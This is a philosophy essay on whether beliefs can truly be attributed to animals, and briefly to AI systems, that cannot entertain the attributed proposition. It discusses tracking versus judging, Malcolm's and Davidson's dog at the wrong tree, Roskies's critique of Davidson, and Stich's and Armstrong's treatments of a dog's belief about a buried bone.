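# Attributing beliefs to animals and AI systems that do not entertain the proposition attributed

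## Judging that something is so and tracking whether it is so

A belief attribution is a statement of the form "S believes that p", for example "Maria believes that the shop is open". People often make such statements about one another, and almost as readily about animals. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals*, a paper that the philosopher Kristin Andrews co-wrote, gives the example "The cat thinks it is time to be fed". This explains why the cat is sitting by its bowl, and lets its owner predict that it will start to complain if nothing happens. Engineers now attribute beliefs to machines too. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book about how to attribute content to AI systems, quotes researchers who wrote in 2019 that SmartBot, a card-playing program, can "believe" that one of its cards has no valid value.

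When an owner says that her cat thinks it is time to be fed, she has in mind a household schedule and feeding as something a person does for an animal. The cat may have neither idea, nor any idea of a set time such as six o'clock. So either her report is false, though useful, or an animal can believe something without having the ideas used to state it. The first option would make much of what people say about animals false. The second requires an explanation of what makes the report true, if the cat's own ideas do not.

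In *Morgan's Quaker Gun and the Species of Belief*, Curry warns theorists against conflating the beliefs that lay people attribute to each other and to other animals in everyday life with the belief states that some cognitive scientists posit. The cat's owner is plainly making an everyday claim, and she can make it without a theory of feline cognition. But everyday claims can be false, and whether hers is false presumably depends at least partly on what goes on in the cat.

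### Propositions, concepts and reports

A proposition is what a that-clause expresses, and it can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard example that "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express one proposition. Belief, hope and doubt are all attitudes towards propositions. The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be so, and the content of Maria's belief is that the shop is open. Things that contain no sentences can also have content. A map that shows the river north of the mountain is accurate or inaccurate depending on where the river is.

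A concept is an ability to think of a thing or kind in a certain way across many thoughts. Someone with the concept of a salmon can think that salmon are fish, wonder whether salmon sleep, and deny that there is any salmon in the fridge. An animal that responds to salmon only by eating it has so far given no sign of having the concept.

To entertain a proposition is to have it in mind through concepts one possesses, whether or not one accepts it. A juror who asks herself whether the witness lied is entertaining the proposition that he did, even if she has no view yet. People entertain only a small part of what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it seems natural to credit people with the belief that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven, and so on. Hardly anyone has ever entertained the proposition that there are fewer than 143,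 but anyone could if asked. If the cat lacks the concepts, it could not entertain the proposition in its owner's report even if prompted, so its case is more puzzling than the familiar fact that people rarely entertain most of their beliefs.

There remains the matter of the reporter's choice of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davy, a preschooler who finds his new teacher, Mrs. Sanchez, too strict. His mother can tell his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict, although Davy has no idea that she is Mexican. Her report is transparent: it stays true when she replaces one term with another for the same person. A report is opaque if such a replacement could make it false, because the report also conveys how the believer thinks of the thing. On an opaque reading "Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong" is true and "Lois Lane believes that Clark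 Kent is strong" is false, though both names belong to one man. (Philosophers also use the Latin labels *de re* for the transparent kind and *de dicto* for the opaque.)

Transparency explains some reports about animals, but not all. An owner may say that her cat thinks the Siamese from number nine is in the garden, and nobody will suppose she means that the cat understands house numbers. Davy does have the idea of someone's being too strict, and his mother only describes the person he thinks is too strict in a different way. But in "it is time to be fed", the doubtful words make up the whole of what the cat supposedly thinks, rather than picking out an object that it has met and thinks of in its own way.

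### Making a judgment

A belief can last for years, whereas a judgment happens at a particular time. Ball, in *Judgment*, takes an example from William Golding's novel *Lord of the Flies*, in which a boy in hiding glimpses a painted hunter and "had judged that it was Bill", but then changes his mind. Ball treats judging as a mental act and considers two models of it. The first, which he takes from Ernest Sosa, is that to judge is to affirm something in an attempt to be right through competence, so a mere guess does not count. The second is that to judge is to activate a belief, old or new. This second model is of little help with animals. If the cat believes that it is time to be fed, the sound of the tin may well activate that belief, but whether the cat has any such belief is what is in dispute.

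Reiland (2019), in *Predication and Two Concepts of Judgment*, points out that philosophers also use "judge" for two rather different acts. In the minimal act, which he calls semantic judging or S-judging, a thinker need only bring to mind an object, say the composer Arvo Pärt, and a property, say being a composer, and predicate the property of the object. The thinker thereby represents Pärt as a composer and so takes a stand on whether he is one. The richer act, epistemic judging or E-judging, is settling a question about how things are in the light of one's evidence. Someone who E-judges has already considered the question, aims to answer it correctly, and responds to reasons that bear on the truth.

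Reiland also treats S-judging as the broader act, since guessing, hypothesizing and E-judging all involve it by representing something as being a certain way. The two acts have different standards as well. An S-judgment is at fault only if it is false, but someone who E-judges on insufficient evidence has failed rationally even if her answer happens to be true. Finally, S-judging can happen below the level of the person, whereas E-judging is something the person does and is responsible for. When it simply looks to someone as though a shirt is red, for example, some mechanism in her may have done the categorizing and predicating, and she finds herself with the result.

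To make a judgment, in the sense that matters for the cat, is to entertain a proposition and take it to be true. The judgment need not rest on evidence. A man who decides on a whim that the shop is open has made a judgment, though a poor one. But he must have the proposition in mind himself. It is not enough for a mechanism in his visual system to predicate one thing of another.

Reiland might well object that this definition gets the order wrong by implying that a thinker first entertains a proposition neutrally and then assents to it. That is close to Scott Soames's view, on which to predicate is merely to entertain. Reiland follows Peter Hanks, who argues that predication must take a stand from the start. If it did not, someone who predicated being a composer of a plumber would have done nothing incorrect, and it would be hard to see how the act had truth conditions at all. On Reiland's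 view, neutrality comes later. Once thinkers can make a certain judgment, they can also grasp what they would be judging without judging it, and they need to do this to judge, for instance, that Pärt is *not* a plumber.

The order makes little difference for the cat, because on either view, judging that it is time to be fed requires bringing that property to mind. An animal that cannot do so does not make that judgment even in the minimal sense, though it might S-judge something else in categories of its own. Hanks suggests that bringing a property to mind means giving oneself a rule for sorting things. Animals certainly sort things, but Reiland concedes that this part of the theory is undeveloped.

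How much this matters depends on how judgment and belief are connected. According to Reiland, H. H. Price, Wilfrid Sellars and Uriah Kriegel all come close to the view that to believe that p is to have a disposition to judge that p when one considers the matter. That view works well for the example of the 143 planets. It also implies that the cat lacks the belief, because a creature that cannot consider whether p has no disposition to judge that p upon considering it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other dispositions that philosophers have thought relevant to belief, such as showing surprise when p turns out false and depending on p in carrying out one's plans. A cat could have both. Anyone who denies that the cat has the belief therefore has to explain why the disposition to judge matters more than the others, and it would beg the question to answer that only creatures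 that can judge have beliefs.

### Tracking a content

Many animals adjust their behaviour to facts they may be unable to think about as such. Scrub jays, ravens, goats and dogs, for example, vary their behaviour to suit what another individual sees or knows. In *Tracking and Representing Others' Mental States*, Butterfill calls this ability "tracking". Tracking someone's mental state means having a process within oneself that "nonaccidentally depends in some way on whether she has that mental state". Representing the mental state is one way to track it, but an individual can also, within limits, track what another sees by representing only her line of sight. Butterfill adds that experiments often measure tracking, and that inferring what an animal represents from what it tracks always requires more than logic.

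He states the definition for mental states only, but it extends easily:

(T) An agent tracks whether p if some process in the agent depends non-accidentally on whether p.

If hunger, the evening light and footsteps in the kitchen make the cat's restlessness depend on whether it is nearly six o'clock, then by (T) the cat tracks whether it is nearly six. It needs no concept of an hour to do so.

Morton, in *From Tracking Relations to Propositional Attitudes*, traces the philosophical use of the term "tracking" to Robert Nozick and compares tracking to a radar system following an aeroplane. He describes it with a series of conditionals. If the mouse is behind the stove, the cat will find it there, if it is under the sink, the cat will find it there, and so on for every place within some range. The connection between where the mouse is and where the cat finds it is more than a run of luck because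 these conditionals hold even for places where the mouse never goes.

As it stands, (T) is too broad. A dog's coat thickens when winter comes, and not by accident. So by (T) the dog tracks whether it is winter, and it would do so even if the season made no difference to its behavior. Nobody would say on that ground alone that the dog believes winter has come. The coat correlates reliably with the season, but two things are missing.

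One requirement for tracking is that the state make a difference to what the agent does. Morton stresses that an animal that can locate a thing can usually use that ability in several ways, such as to catch the thing, follow it or touch it. Accounts of belief tend to include a similar requirement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Fred Dretske takes beliefs to require an integrated set of systems whose function is to track features of the world, acquired partly through learning and poised to guide behaviour. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) requires more of belief. It holds that an agent that believes that p should use p as an unconditional premise in further reasoning as well as act on it, which is more than one does with a working hypothesis. Tracking as such does not require reasoning from premises.

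The other missing element is the possibility of error. Dretske discusses bacteria containing tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. North of the equator, magnetic north lies downwards, so the magnets steer the bacteria into deep water, away from oxygen, which is toxic to them. If one of these bacteria were moved to the southern hemisphere, its magnet would steer it up towards the surface. It would then be natural to say that its state is wrong about where the safe water is, because the magnet has the function of pointing to safe water and can fail to perform it. Dretske does not credit the bacteria with beliefs, since they lack the necessary learning and complexity, but he regards the exact boundary as a matter of terminology. Morton describes a person who, looking at an object through a panel that bends the light, points five degrees to one side of it. She would also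 reach for it and shine a torch at it five degrees to that side. All her actions miss in the same way, which is a good reason to say that she takes the object to be where it is not.

An agent tracks the content p if it is in a kind of state that depends non-accidentally on whether p is true, guides what the agent does, and can be wrong. The dependence only has to hold for that kind of state within some normal range of conditions. If it had to hold on every occasion, nothing could track p while being wrong about it.

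Tracking of this sort may seem to be the same thing as representing. Zawidzki raises this objection in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*, which responds to an earlier paper by Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly. Butterfill and Apperly want to say that an animal that avoids poisonous food by its smell can track toxicity while representing only an odour. But according to Ruth Millikan's theory of content, a state represents whatever it enables the animal to track in a way that serves the animal's needs. The animal evolved its sensitivity to the smell because this helped it avoid toxic food, so the state represents toxicity. Relying on smell does not make the animal's case inferior, since people also detect poison through its effects on their senses. Zawidzki asks what more representing requires if tracking is not enough. He suspects that Butterfill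 and Apperly take the difference to be one of degree, with tracking gradually becoming representing as an individual copes with a wider variety of tasks. He objects that it would then be unclear how experiments could distinguish their theory from a rival one.

This is a fair demand to make of anyone who holds that a tracking animal represents only its cues, but it does much less to undermine the contrast between tracking and judging. Even if the animal's state represents toxicity in Millikan's sense, it may only stop the animal from eating, whereas a concept of the toxic would let the animal wonder whether the pond is toxic as well as the berries. The idea of a difference in degree does carry over, since a state can be put to more or fewer uses. We should not expect a sharp line between an animal that tracks toxicity very flexibly and one that has some concept of it.

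The objection matters more for the state's own truth condition, which is what must be so for the state to be accurate, given how it represents things. Suppose a harmless plant smells poisonous and the animal leaves it alone. The state is accurate if it concerns the odour, but inaccurate if Millikan is right. An observer who says the animal wrongly thinks the plant is poisonous has in effect sided with Millikan, unless she has some other ground for her report.

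Several philosophers distinguish "making" a judgment from "tracking" a content, though not in exactly those terms. Butterfill contrasts tracking with representing, Morton contrasts tracking relations with propositional attitudes, and Norman Malcolm distinguished thinking that something is so from having the thought that it is so. Morton goes furthest, proposing that "she knows that the bird is a towhee" is basically a convenient way of saying that she identifies the bird as a towhee, and that talk of attitudes to propositions could have grown out of talk about such relations. If he is right, attributing a belief to a cat watching a mouse is closer to the basic use of belief-talk than attributing one to a juror weighing testimony. Morton admits that it is unclear how many beliefs this account covers.

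### Three questions about any report

If an agent must be able to entertain p in order to believe that p, then tracking whether p is never enough for belief, and the cat's owner has said something false. Otherwise, there must be agents that believe things they could never judge to be so.

If there are such beliefs, what has to connect the agent's state with the particular proposition in the report? Suppose a household feeds its cat at six. The day after the clocks go back in autumn, the cat is at its bowl at five, and the owner says, "She thinks it's six." If the cat's state concerns only how long it has been since the last meal, the state is accurate but the proposition in the report is false. On an ordinary day, when the state is accurate, the proposition is true too, because the owner can hold the feeding schedule fixed. We can call a fact that the reporter holds fixed in this way an anchor,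 and say that there is a truth-guarantee when, given the anchors, the agent's state cannot be accurate unless the reported proposition is true.

Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to be a system whose behaviour is well explained by attributing that belief. On this view, the owner's report needs no further analysis, since it works well enough for her to know when to expect the cat. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many similar attributions might yield identical predictions in every situation that anyone cares about, and that there may then be no fact about which of them is right. "The cat thinks it is time to be fed", "the cat thinks food is coming" and "the cat thinks the tin is about to open" attribute belief in three different propositions, but all predict that the cat will be beside its bowl at six.

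## The dog at the wrong tree: thinking that something is so without having the thought

Norman Malcolm held that an animal can think that something is so even if it could never put the proposition to itself. In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1972) he describes a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs toward an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve. It rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches, and the people watching from a window say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak tree." Donald Davidson retells the story in *Rational Animals* (1982) to dispute it. He reports Malcolm's view that someone who says this would almost surely be right, and would have the kind of evidence the attribution needs.

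The cat is up the maple, so its location cannot explain why the dog is barking at the oak. Something about the dog has to explain that, and the explanation seems to be that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. But the dog may have no concept of an oak as opposed to a maple, or of a tree as opposed to any other tall thing that cats escape up. If it has no such concepts, and believing that the cat went up the oak requires the ability to entertain that proposition, then the people at the window are wrong to say that the dog believes it.

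### Thinking it and having the thought

Malcolm was willing to say that the dog thinks that the cat is up the tree, but not that it has the thought that the cat is up the tree. According to Österman's *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, he separated the two phrases because "has the thought" implies that the dog has framed a proposition, and the people watching from the window don't imply that when they say what the dog thinks.

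People, too, can think that something is so without having the thought, as many do when they think that there are fewer than 143 planets. Malcolm's narrow use of "thought" also helps in interpreting Descartes, who denied that animals have thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, citing Malcolm, takes Descartes to have meant thoughts that one entertains, brings to mind or is suddenly struck by. Even if he was right that dogs have no such thoughts, a dog may still be able to think that a cat is up a tree.

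Davidson reports Malcolm's distinction differently. In Davidson's version, a creature thinks that p if it is aware that p, and has the thought that p if it is aware that it is aware that p. Having the thought then requires more than framing a proposition. A child who says to herself "the cat went up the oak" has framed the proposition, but she may not have attended to her own awareness at all. Entertaining a proposition requires only framing it, so Österman's version is the one that bears on whether a believer must be able to entertain what it believes.

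So far the distinction rests largely on what sounds natural to say. This is thin support for a claim about dogs, since it also sounds natural to say that a phone thinks it is in Paris. Malcolm's later writing suggests that he would not have wanted any deeper support. Österman quotes a passage in which Malcolm says that crediting a cat at a mouse hole with the belief that a mouse may come out only places what the cat does within a larger pattern of cats seeking mice. On this view, the belief is the behaviour in those circumstances, rather than a source of it. Österman denies that this is behaviourism, because Malcolm does not reduce the mental to bodily movement. Malcolm thinks that we cannot describe what the cat is doing without mental words.

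On this later view, it is hard to see how the dog's belief could explain why it is at the oak. Malcolm can point to the chase and to what the dog would do if the cat jumped down. But if thinking that the cat is in the oak just is barking there after such a chase, then saying that the dog thinks so does not tell us why it chose that tree. Tracking, as defined earlier, involves a state that guides what the agent does, so anyone who explains the dog's mistake in terms of tracking already disagrees with Malcolm's later view. The distinction between thinking that p and having the thought that p does not depend on his view of what beliefs are.

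### The oldest tree in sight

Davidson doubted that Malcolm's observers were entitled to their report. He points out that the oak is the oldest tree in view, and asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in view, or that it went up the same tree as the last time the dog chased it. Such questions make sense when asked about the observers, who may know which tree the cat seemed to climb without knowing that it is the oldest. Davidson finds them hard to make sense of when asked about the dog, and he concludes that there seems to be no way to distinguish between quite different things that the dog might believe.

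An obvious answer is that the report is transparent. It concerns that particular tree, however the dog thinks of it. Davidson replies that a transparent report only spares the reporter from having to produce the believer's own description of the tree. It still implies that the believer has one. His argument then goes roughly like this:

(H1) To believe that the cat went up that oak, the dog must think of the oak under some description, for example as a tree.

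To think of something as a tree, a creature must have many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn.

(H3) A creature has such a network of beliefs only if its behaviour shows a very complex pattern, and only creatures with language show that pattern.

(H4) The dog has no language.

(H5) So the dog does not believe that the cat went up that oak.

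Davidson is a holist about belief: he thinks a belief gets its identity from its place among other beliefs. He does not think everyone with the concept of a tree must share a fixed list of beliefs. Some of the surrounding beliefs are general, such as that cats can climb, and others concern one animal or place, such as that the cat that just ran past cannot have gone far. Beliefs are also logically related, so a creature with one belief must have a largely coherent set of them. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stephen Stich uses a different holism to raise a different worry, about whether anyone can state what a dog believes.

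The weakest of these premises is (H3). Davidson reaches it by assuming that an observer can, under favourable circumstances, tell what an agent believes. He adds that we very soon come to beliefs, perhaps that trees need water, where we have no idea how to tell whether a dog has them. But our inability to tell whether the dog has a belief doesn't show that the dog lacks it. Davidson claims less for these considerations than (H5) does. He says they point towards language but don't demonstrate that thought requires it, and suggest only that there probably can't be much thought without language.

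His two questions are also less empty than he makes them sound. If a dog never treats trees differently according to their age, we have no reason to credit it with any idea of the oldest tree, so the sensible answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second might be yes. If the dog lost the cat at the oak on Monday, and on Tuesday runs straight there before the cat gets near it, that is evidence that the dog remembers the place. Behaviour can therefore rule out some descriptions of what the dog believes and support others. It may never narrow them down to one, but (H5) follows from that only if a belief has to be as specific as the English sentence that reports it.

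In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies makes a similar complaint about the form of the reasoning. Davidson suggests that beliefs and sentences both have definite, opaque contents. Roskies objects that it does not follow that a believer needs sentences, unless nothing else could have such contents. She also asks whether all human beliefs have definite content.

Language is not always the better guide to what someone believes or wants. Pompe-Alama (2015), in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, imagines a neighbour who says he is saving up for a summer holiday. The next day he walks into a casino where he usually loses a fair amount. Most of us would trust what he does over what he says. This is a reason not to treat speech as the only evidence, but it is not enough to justify attributing beliefs to the dog. The neighbour can speak, and we understand his visit partly because we can credit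 him with ideas about money and luck that he could put into words.

Gozzano (2007), in *The Beliefs of Mute Animals*, accepts more of Davidson's case than most critics do. He agrees that a believer's way of picking something out must make a difference, but he denies that picking it out requires concepts. Someone can see that the patch of red on the left is darker than the one on the right without having a concept of either shade. Gozzano then places the dog between a water gauge and a person. A gauge that indicates water also indicates H2O, and it can be wrong only if part of it malfunctions, so correcting it means repairing it. A person can believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, although Tully is Cicero. The dog's state is coarser than the person's, since many descriptions of the tree, though not all, would serve equally well to predict what the dog does.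 Unlike the gauge, the dog can be wrong even when its eyes and nose work perfectly, and we have to give it more information to correct it.

Whether information can correct an error marks out the middle position better than whether the error occurs without a malfunction. A magnetic bacterium carried to the southern hemisphere is wrong about where the safe water is, even though nothing in it has broken, and nothing it could detect would turn it round. The dog, however, would go to the maple if it glimpsed the cat's tail there. Gozzano's intermediate grade thus gives (H1) a weaker reading, which the dog satisfies because it has a way of picking out the oak: it sees it, smells it and can find it again.

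### Thoughts without parts, and states of affairs

Hans-Johann Glock also denies that the dog needs the concepts used to report its belief, but his argument is about what a thought is. *Can Animals Judge?* (2010) targets an argument whose premises are that nobody can entertain a thought without possessing the concepts that make it up, and that nobody can possess concepts without language. Glock traces the appeal of the first premise to two assumptions, both of which he rejects. One is that a proposition is a whole with concepts as its parts. The other is that "believes" stands for a relation between a believer and such a whole. If both were true, a dog without the concept of an oak would lack part of any proposition containing that concept, and so could not be related to the whole.

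We can take the that-clause in a belief attribution to specify how things would have to be for the dog to be right. The clause does this as a whole, so its separate words need not correspond to separate items in the dog's mind, just as a parcel can weigh five kilos without containing the number five. Glock calls such an attribution "holodoxastic", meaning that it attributes a whole thought without implying that the thinker has concepts for its parts.

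This explains why a missing concept need not make the report false, but not what makes it true. "The cat went up the oldest tree in sight" is a whole as well, and we still need to know why it describes the dog's state less well than the sentence about the oak, if it does. In an earlier paper (2000), Glock concludes that we can ascribe only simple thoughts to animals, and that even this is incongruous, because the rich idiom we use has conceptual connections that go beyond the behaviour we apply it to. That seems right, and it preserves part of (H2). The owner's word "oak" is connected with acorns, timber and autumn, but nothing the dog does is connected with any of them. This may be a reason to take the report to mean less than it would if it were about a person.

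The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a different object for belief, the state of affairs. A state of affairs is a way things are or might have been, such as the cat's being in that oak. It includes the cat and the tree themselves but not how anyone thinks of them. *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* starts from conditions that most theories accept, including that beliefs help explain action, together with desires, needs and circumstances. On Marcus's account, a person believes that something is so if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if that state of affairs obtains.

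Marcus's example is a man in the desert with his dog. Both are thirsty, see what looks like water, and head for it. Even if it is a mirage, each is acting as if there were water there, and so each believes there is. The man can also act as if there were water by telling a companion that it is ahead. But this is one disposition among several, and Marcus sees no reason to deny that a creature without it can have beliefs.

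This makes (H1) false, because the dog at the oak doesn't have to think of the tree under a description, only to be disposed to act as if the cat were in it. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, defends Marcus's idea that the objects of belief are, in some important sense, not the things that are true or false, and finds that it fits well with her emphasis on dispositions. On this view, what the dog believes is nothing like a sentence, so it is less surprising that the dog can believe it without having any sentences.

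Treating beliefs as relations to states of affairs causes more problems for people than for dogs. Superman's being strong is the same state of affairs as Clark Kent's being strong, yet Lois Lane seems to believe that Superman is strong and not that Clark Kent is. Marcus also argued that nobody can believe anything impossible. Richard reviews her arguments without endorsing them. One reason to doubt her conclusion is that a student who mixes up her Romans certainly seems to believe that Tully was not Cicero. But no dog knows one man by two names, so a theory too coarse for the beliefs of people who talk might be about right for an animal that doesn't. It would then be odd, though, to insist that "believes" means exactly the same thing in both cases.

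(H2) is the most defensible premise in the argument from holism if it is read as a limit on judging. To judge that the cat went up the oak, a creature must have the concept of an oak. A creature with no other thoughts about oaks would not have that concept, and it would be hard to say why its one thought concerned oaks in particular. But the dog can track where the cat went without satisfying (H2). The dog's state depends on which way the cat ran, at least when the dog gets a proper look. That state leads the dog to a particular trunk, and it can be wrong. None of this requires the dog to have any belief about whether trees burn.

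### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson put more weight on another line of thought, which appears in "Thought and Talk" (1975) as well as in *Rational Animals*. Roskies, who reconstructs it from the two essays, calls it his Master Argument. It concerns propositional attitudes, such as belief, hope and fear:

(B1) If a creature has propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.

(B2) If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.

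(B3) If it has the concept of belief, it has language.

(B4) So if a creature has propositional attitudes, it has language.

Few would dispute (B1), since it is hard to fear that a cat has escaped while believing nothing at all. Malcolm thought that language separates creatures that merely think from those that also have the concept of a thought. With (B2), Davidson instead holds that a creature must have the concept of a thought in order to think. On his view, people must be capable of having beliefs about beliefs, but they need not notice themselves thinking whenever they think something.

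His defence of (B2) relies on surprise. Suppose someone believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. His belief has changed, but that alone does not amount to surprise. To be surprised, he must be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, so he must believe, among other things, that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson then claims that anything with the general stock of beliefs that any single belief requires must be capable of this kind of surprise. Being startled does not count, since a loud noise can startle a creature that had no expectations.

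Davidson allows that surprise might show itself without words. He borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth, has no language, and is watched through one-way mirrors. He heats a shiny piece of metal and finds that he cannot hammer it out. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, leaps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Weiss concludes that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objects that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements begs the question, but he agrees that if Arthur is really surprised, he has reflective thoughts and therefore beliefs.

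That leaves (B3). A belief can be true or false, so to have the concept of belief is to have the idea of a reality independent of what one believes. Davidson holds that communication in language is enough to give a creature this idea. Two people who disagree about where the cat went must have the same proposition in mind, and each must take the other to be talking about a world they share. But (B3) requires that communication in language be the only way to acquire the idea, and Davidson admits that he does not know how to show this, so he offers an analogy instead. A man bolted to the ground could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance, whereas someone who can move about can take a second bearing. Davidson suggests that another speaker gives us the second bearing we need to think of things as being a certain way regardless of how we take them to be.

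Roskies objects that "concept of belief" can mean at least three things, and that no single meaning makes both (B2) and (B3) true. In the most demanding sense, having the concept means being able to pass a false-belief test, in which a child has to recognise that someone else is wrong about the world. By the usual account, children pass at about four. But children of two and three already talk, and say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so (B2) is false in this sense. Some psychologists, including Onishi and Baillargeon, have concluded from tests without words that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak. If they are right, (B3) is false instead.

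In the least demanding sense, a creature has the concept of belief if it grasps that things can differ from how it takes them to be. Roskies thinks that infants and monkeys meet this condition, and her evidence is the surprise that Davidson asked for. In experiments by Karen Wynn (1992), infants as young as five months watched someone put a toy behind a screen and then add another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Other researchers have used the same method on nonhuman primates, which also look longer at unexpected outcomes. So creatures without language can be surprised, and (B3) is false in this sense too.

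The remaining, intermediate sense is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Roskies cites an experiment by Hare and colleagues (2000), in which subordinate animals approached food in the presence of a dominant male only if he could not see the food. (She calls them rhesus monkeys, though the study's title refers to chimpanzees.) She admits that this is not yet evidence that the animals attribute beliefs, and that there is no compelling evidence that any nonhuman animal does. There may be further senses. In *Awareness of Belief*, Butterfill asks whether someone could be aware that Tom thinks it isn't raining and that Molly thinks it is, without understanding that one of them must be mistaken. Such a person would know that beliefs vary but would lack the idea that they can be false, which Davidson considers essential.

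Roskies thinks the argument seems persuasive because we read (B2) with an undemanding concept of belief and (B3) with a demanding one. Each premise then looks true, but the two use different concepts, so (B4) does not follow.

Roskies's case is strongest against the demanding sense, because it does not depend on how the dispute about infants turns out. She grants that the early results may reflect something short of a real understanding of belief, and mentions work by Susan Carey, unpublished at the time, that questions how to interpret some of this research. But even if infants turn out not to understand false beliefs, her case can still rest on the talkative three-year-olds who fail the test.

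The looking-time experiments are less decisive. An infant that looks longer at one toy has presumably registered a mismatch between what it expected and what it sees. Roskies argues that if it also gives its senses priority over the expectation, it has in essence recognised that beliefs can fail to match the world. Davidson could fairly reply that a simple mechanism might compare expectation with perception and redirect attention, without the infant believing that its earlier belief was false.

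This reply would undermine (B2), however, because the more surprise requires, the less obvious it is that every believer must be capable of it. Suppose the cat miaows from the maple, and the dog leaves the oak and runs to the maple. In an ordinary sense the dog has changed its mind. Davidson himself says that this sort of change falls short of surprise, and he claims, without much argument, that a believer must be capable of surprise as well. Pompe-Alama suggests that someone needs the concept of belief to recognise herself as a believer, and questions whether she also needs it simply to believe something.

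*Animal Belief* (2000) also finds Davidson's argument inadequate but defends his conclusion. It holds that a believer must be able to distinguish changes in its beliefs from changes in the world, and that this takes counterfactual thought, which requires language. For example, the dog might be running to the maple because the cat has jumped across from the oak, or because the cat was never in the oak. As far as anyone at the window can see, the dog treats these alike. The difference hardly matters for catching cats, and the dog's state has corrected itself either way. It would matter a good deal to someone trying to settle whether the cat had gone up the oak, because the miaow is evidence against that only if the cat has not moved in the meantime.

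So (B2) has some plausibility as a condition on the richer kind of judging that Reiland calls epistemic, in which a thinker settles a question in the light of her evidence. It is hard to see how anyone could aim to get an answer right, and give it up when the evidence turned against it, without the idea that an answer can be wrong. (B2) is much less plausible as a condition on simply representing a thing as being a certain way. Tracking does not require it at all, since the dog's state must be capable of being wrong, but the dog need not be able to think of it as wrong. (B3) is more uncertain, since Davidson offers an analogy for it and Roskies's counterexamples are contestable in the senses that matter most. If (B3) is true, a dog can never ask itself whether it has picked the wrong tree, although people might still explain its barking by saying that it has.

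## The dog and the buried bone: believing something we cannot state exactly

Fido watches his owner bury a meaty bone in the back yard, and soon afterwards he goes out and paws at the spot. Most of us would say that he believes there is a meaty bone buried there and wants to get at it. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), Stich uses this case to set up a dilemma. The explanation seems as good as our explanations of what people do, which suggests that animals have beliefs. But Stich thinks that no sentence in our language says what Fido believes, and it is odd to explain what a dog does by a belief that nobody can state.

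Davidson doubted that a dog could have beliefs at all. Someone who is sure that Fido believes something still faces Stich's puzzle, because she has to say what that belief is.

### The case for and the case against

The case for animal beliefs starts from the way we ordinarily explain behaviour. Stich treats this as a rough theory about two kinds of functional state, beliefs and desires. On this theory, a state is a belief because of how it relates to perception, to other such states and to behaviour, whatever it is physically made of. Going without food produces a desire for food, and seeing a bone go into the dish produces a belief about the dish. Beliefs also produce further beliefs. If Fido believes that his owner will open the door when he scratches at it, and that he can reach a bone once the door is open, he may infer that scratching will get him to the bone. The theory also allows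 Fido to believe that there is a bone in the next room and still stay where he is, because he also believes that he would get an electric shock in there, or because he isn't thinking about the bone at the time.

Suppose a man sees his wife put some beer in the refrigerator. A few hours later, while eating something salty, he says he would like a beer and goes to get one. It is hard to imagine a plausible explanation of this that doesn't mention what he wants and believes. If we replace the beer with a bone and drop the remark, we can tell the same story about a dog. Stich admits that some future theory might explain what dogs do without mentioning beliefs or desires. But he thinks it would be remarkable if nobody could adapt that theory to people as well, because dogs and people are closely related and behave similarly. Andrews has argued that the science of animal minds needs explanations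 in mental terms, and that these need not involve objectionable anthropomorphism.

The case against goes roughly like this:

(D1) Fido knows almost nothing about bones, and nobody could teach him much more.

(D2) A person who knew that little about bones, and could not learn more, would not have the concept of a bone.

(D3) So Fido does not have the concept of a bone, and does not believe that there is a bone in the yard.

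(D4) The same reasoning applies to just about any other belief that we might attribute to Fido.

(D5) So we cannot say what Fido believes, and cannot explain what he does in terms of his beliefs.

In support of (D1), Stich points out that Fido presumably has no beliefs about where bones come from or what they do in a body. Fido would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale. He would be fooled by a good fake, such as realistic plastic partly covered in flavoured soy protein, and nothing we could do would count as explaining to him how it differs from a real bone.

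Someone who agrees with Glock that the words of a that-clause need not match concepts in the dog's mind will reject the step to (D3). But the fake bone is a problem for this view too. If the clause is supposed to specify what would make Fido right, we need to know whether he is right when the buried object is plastic. "Fido believes that there is a bone there" implies that he is wrong, which is far from clear.

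### Armstrong's way out

David Armstrong discussed a very similar dog in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) and proposed that our reports of what animals believe are transparent. Stich quotes the main passages. Armstrong thinks an opaque report is more fundamental because it gives the belief's actual content. A transparent report lets us talk about a belief without stating its content, which is useful when we don't know it.

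Armstrong's example is a dog that believes its master is at the door. According to Armstrong, the dog's belief has the form R(*a*, *b*). Here *a* is a canine concept that picks out the person we call the dog's master, and *b* is a canine concept that picks out the thing we call the door. R is a canine concept that applies to the same pairs of things, or much the same pairs, as our word "at" in such sentences. We do not know what these concepts are like from the inside. Finding out the exact content of the dog's belief may take, in Armstrong's phrase, "generations of work by animal psychologists".

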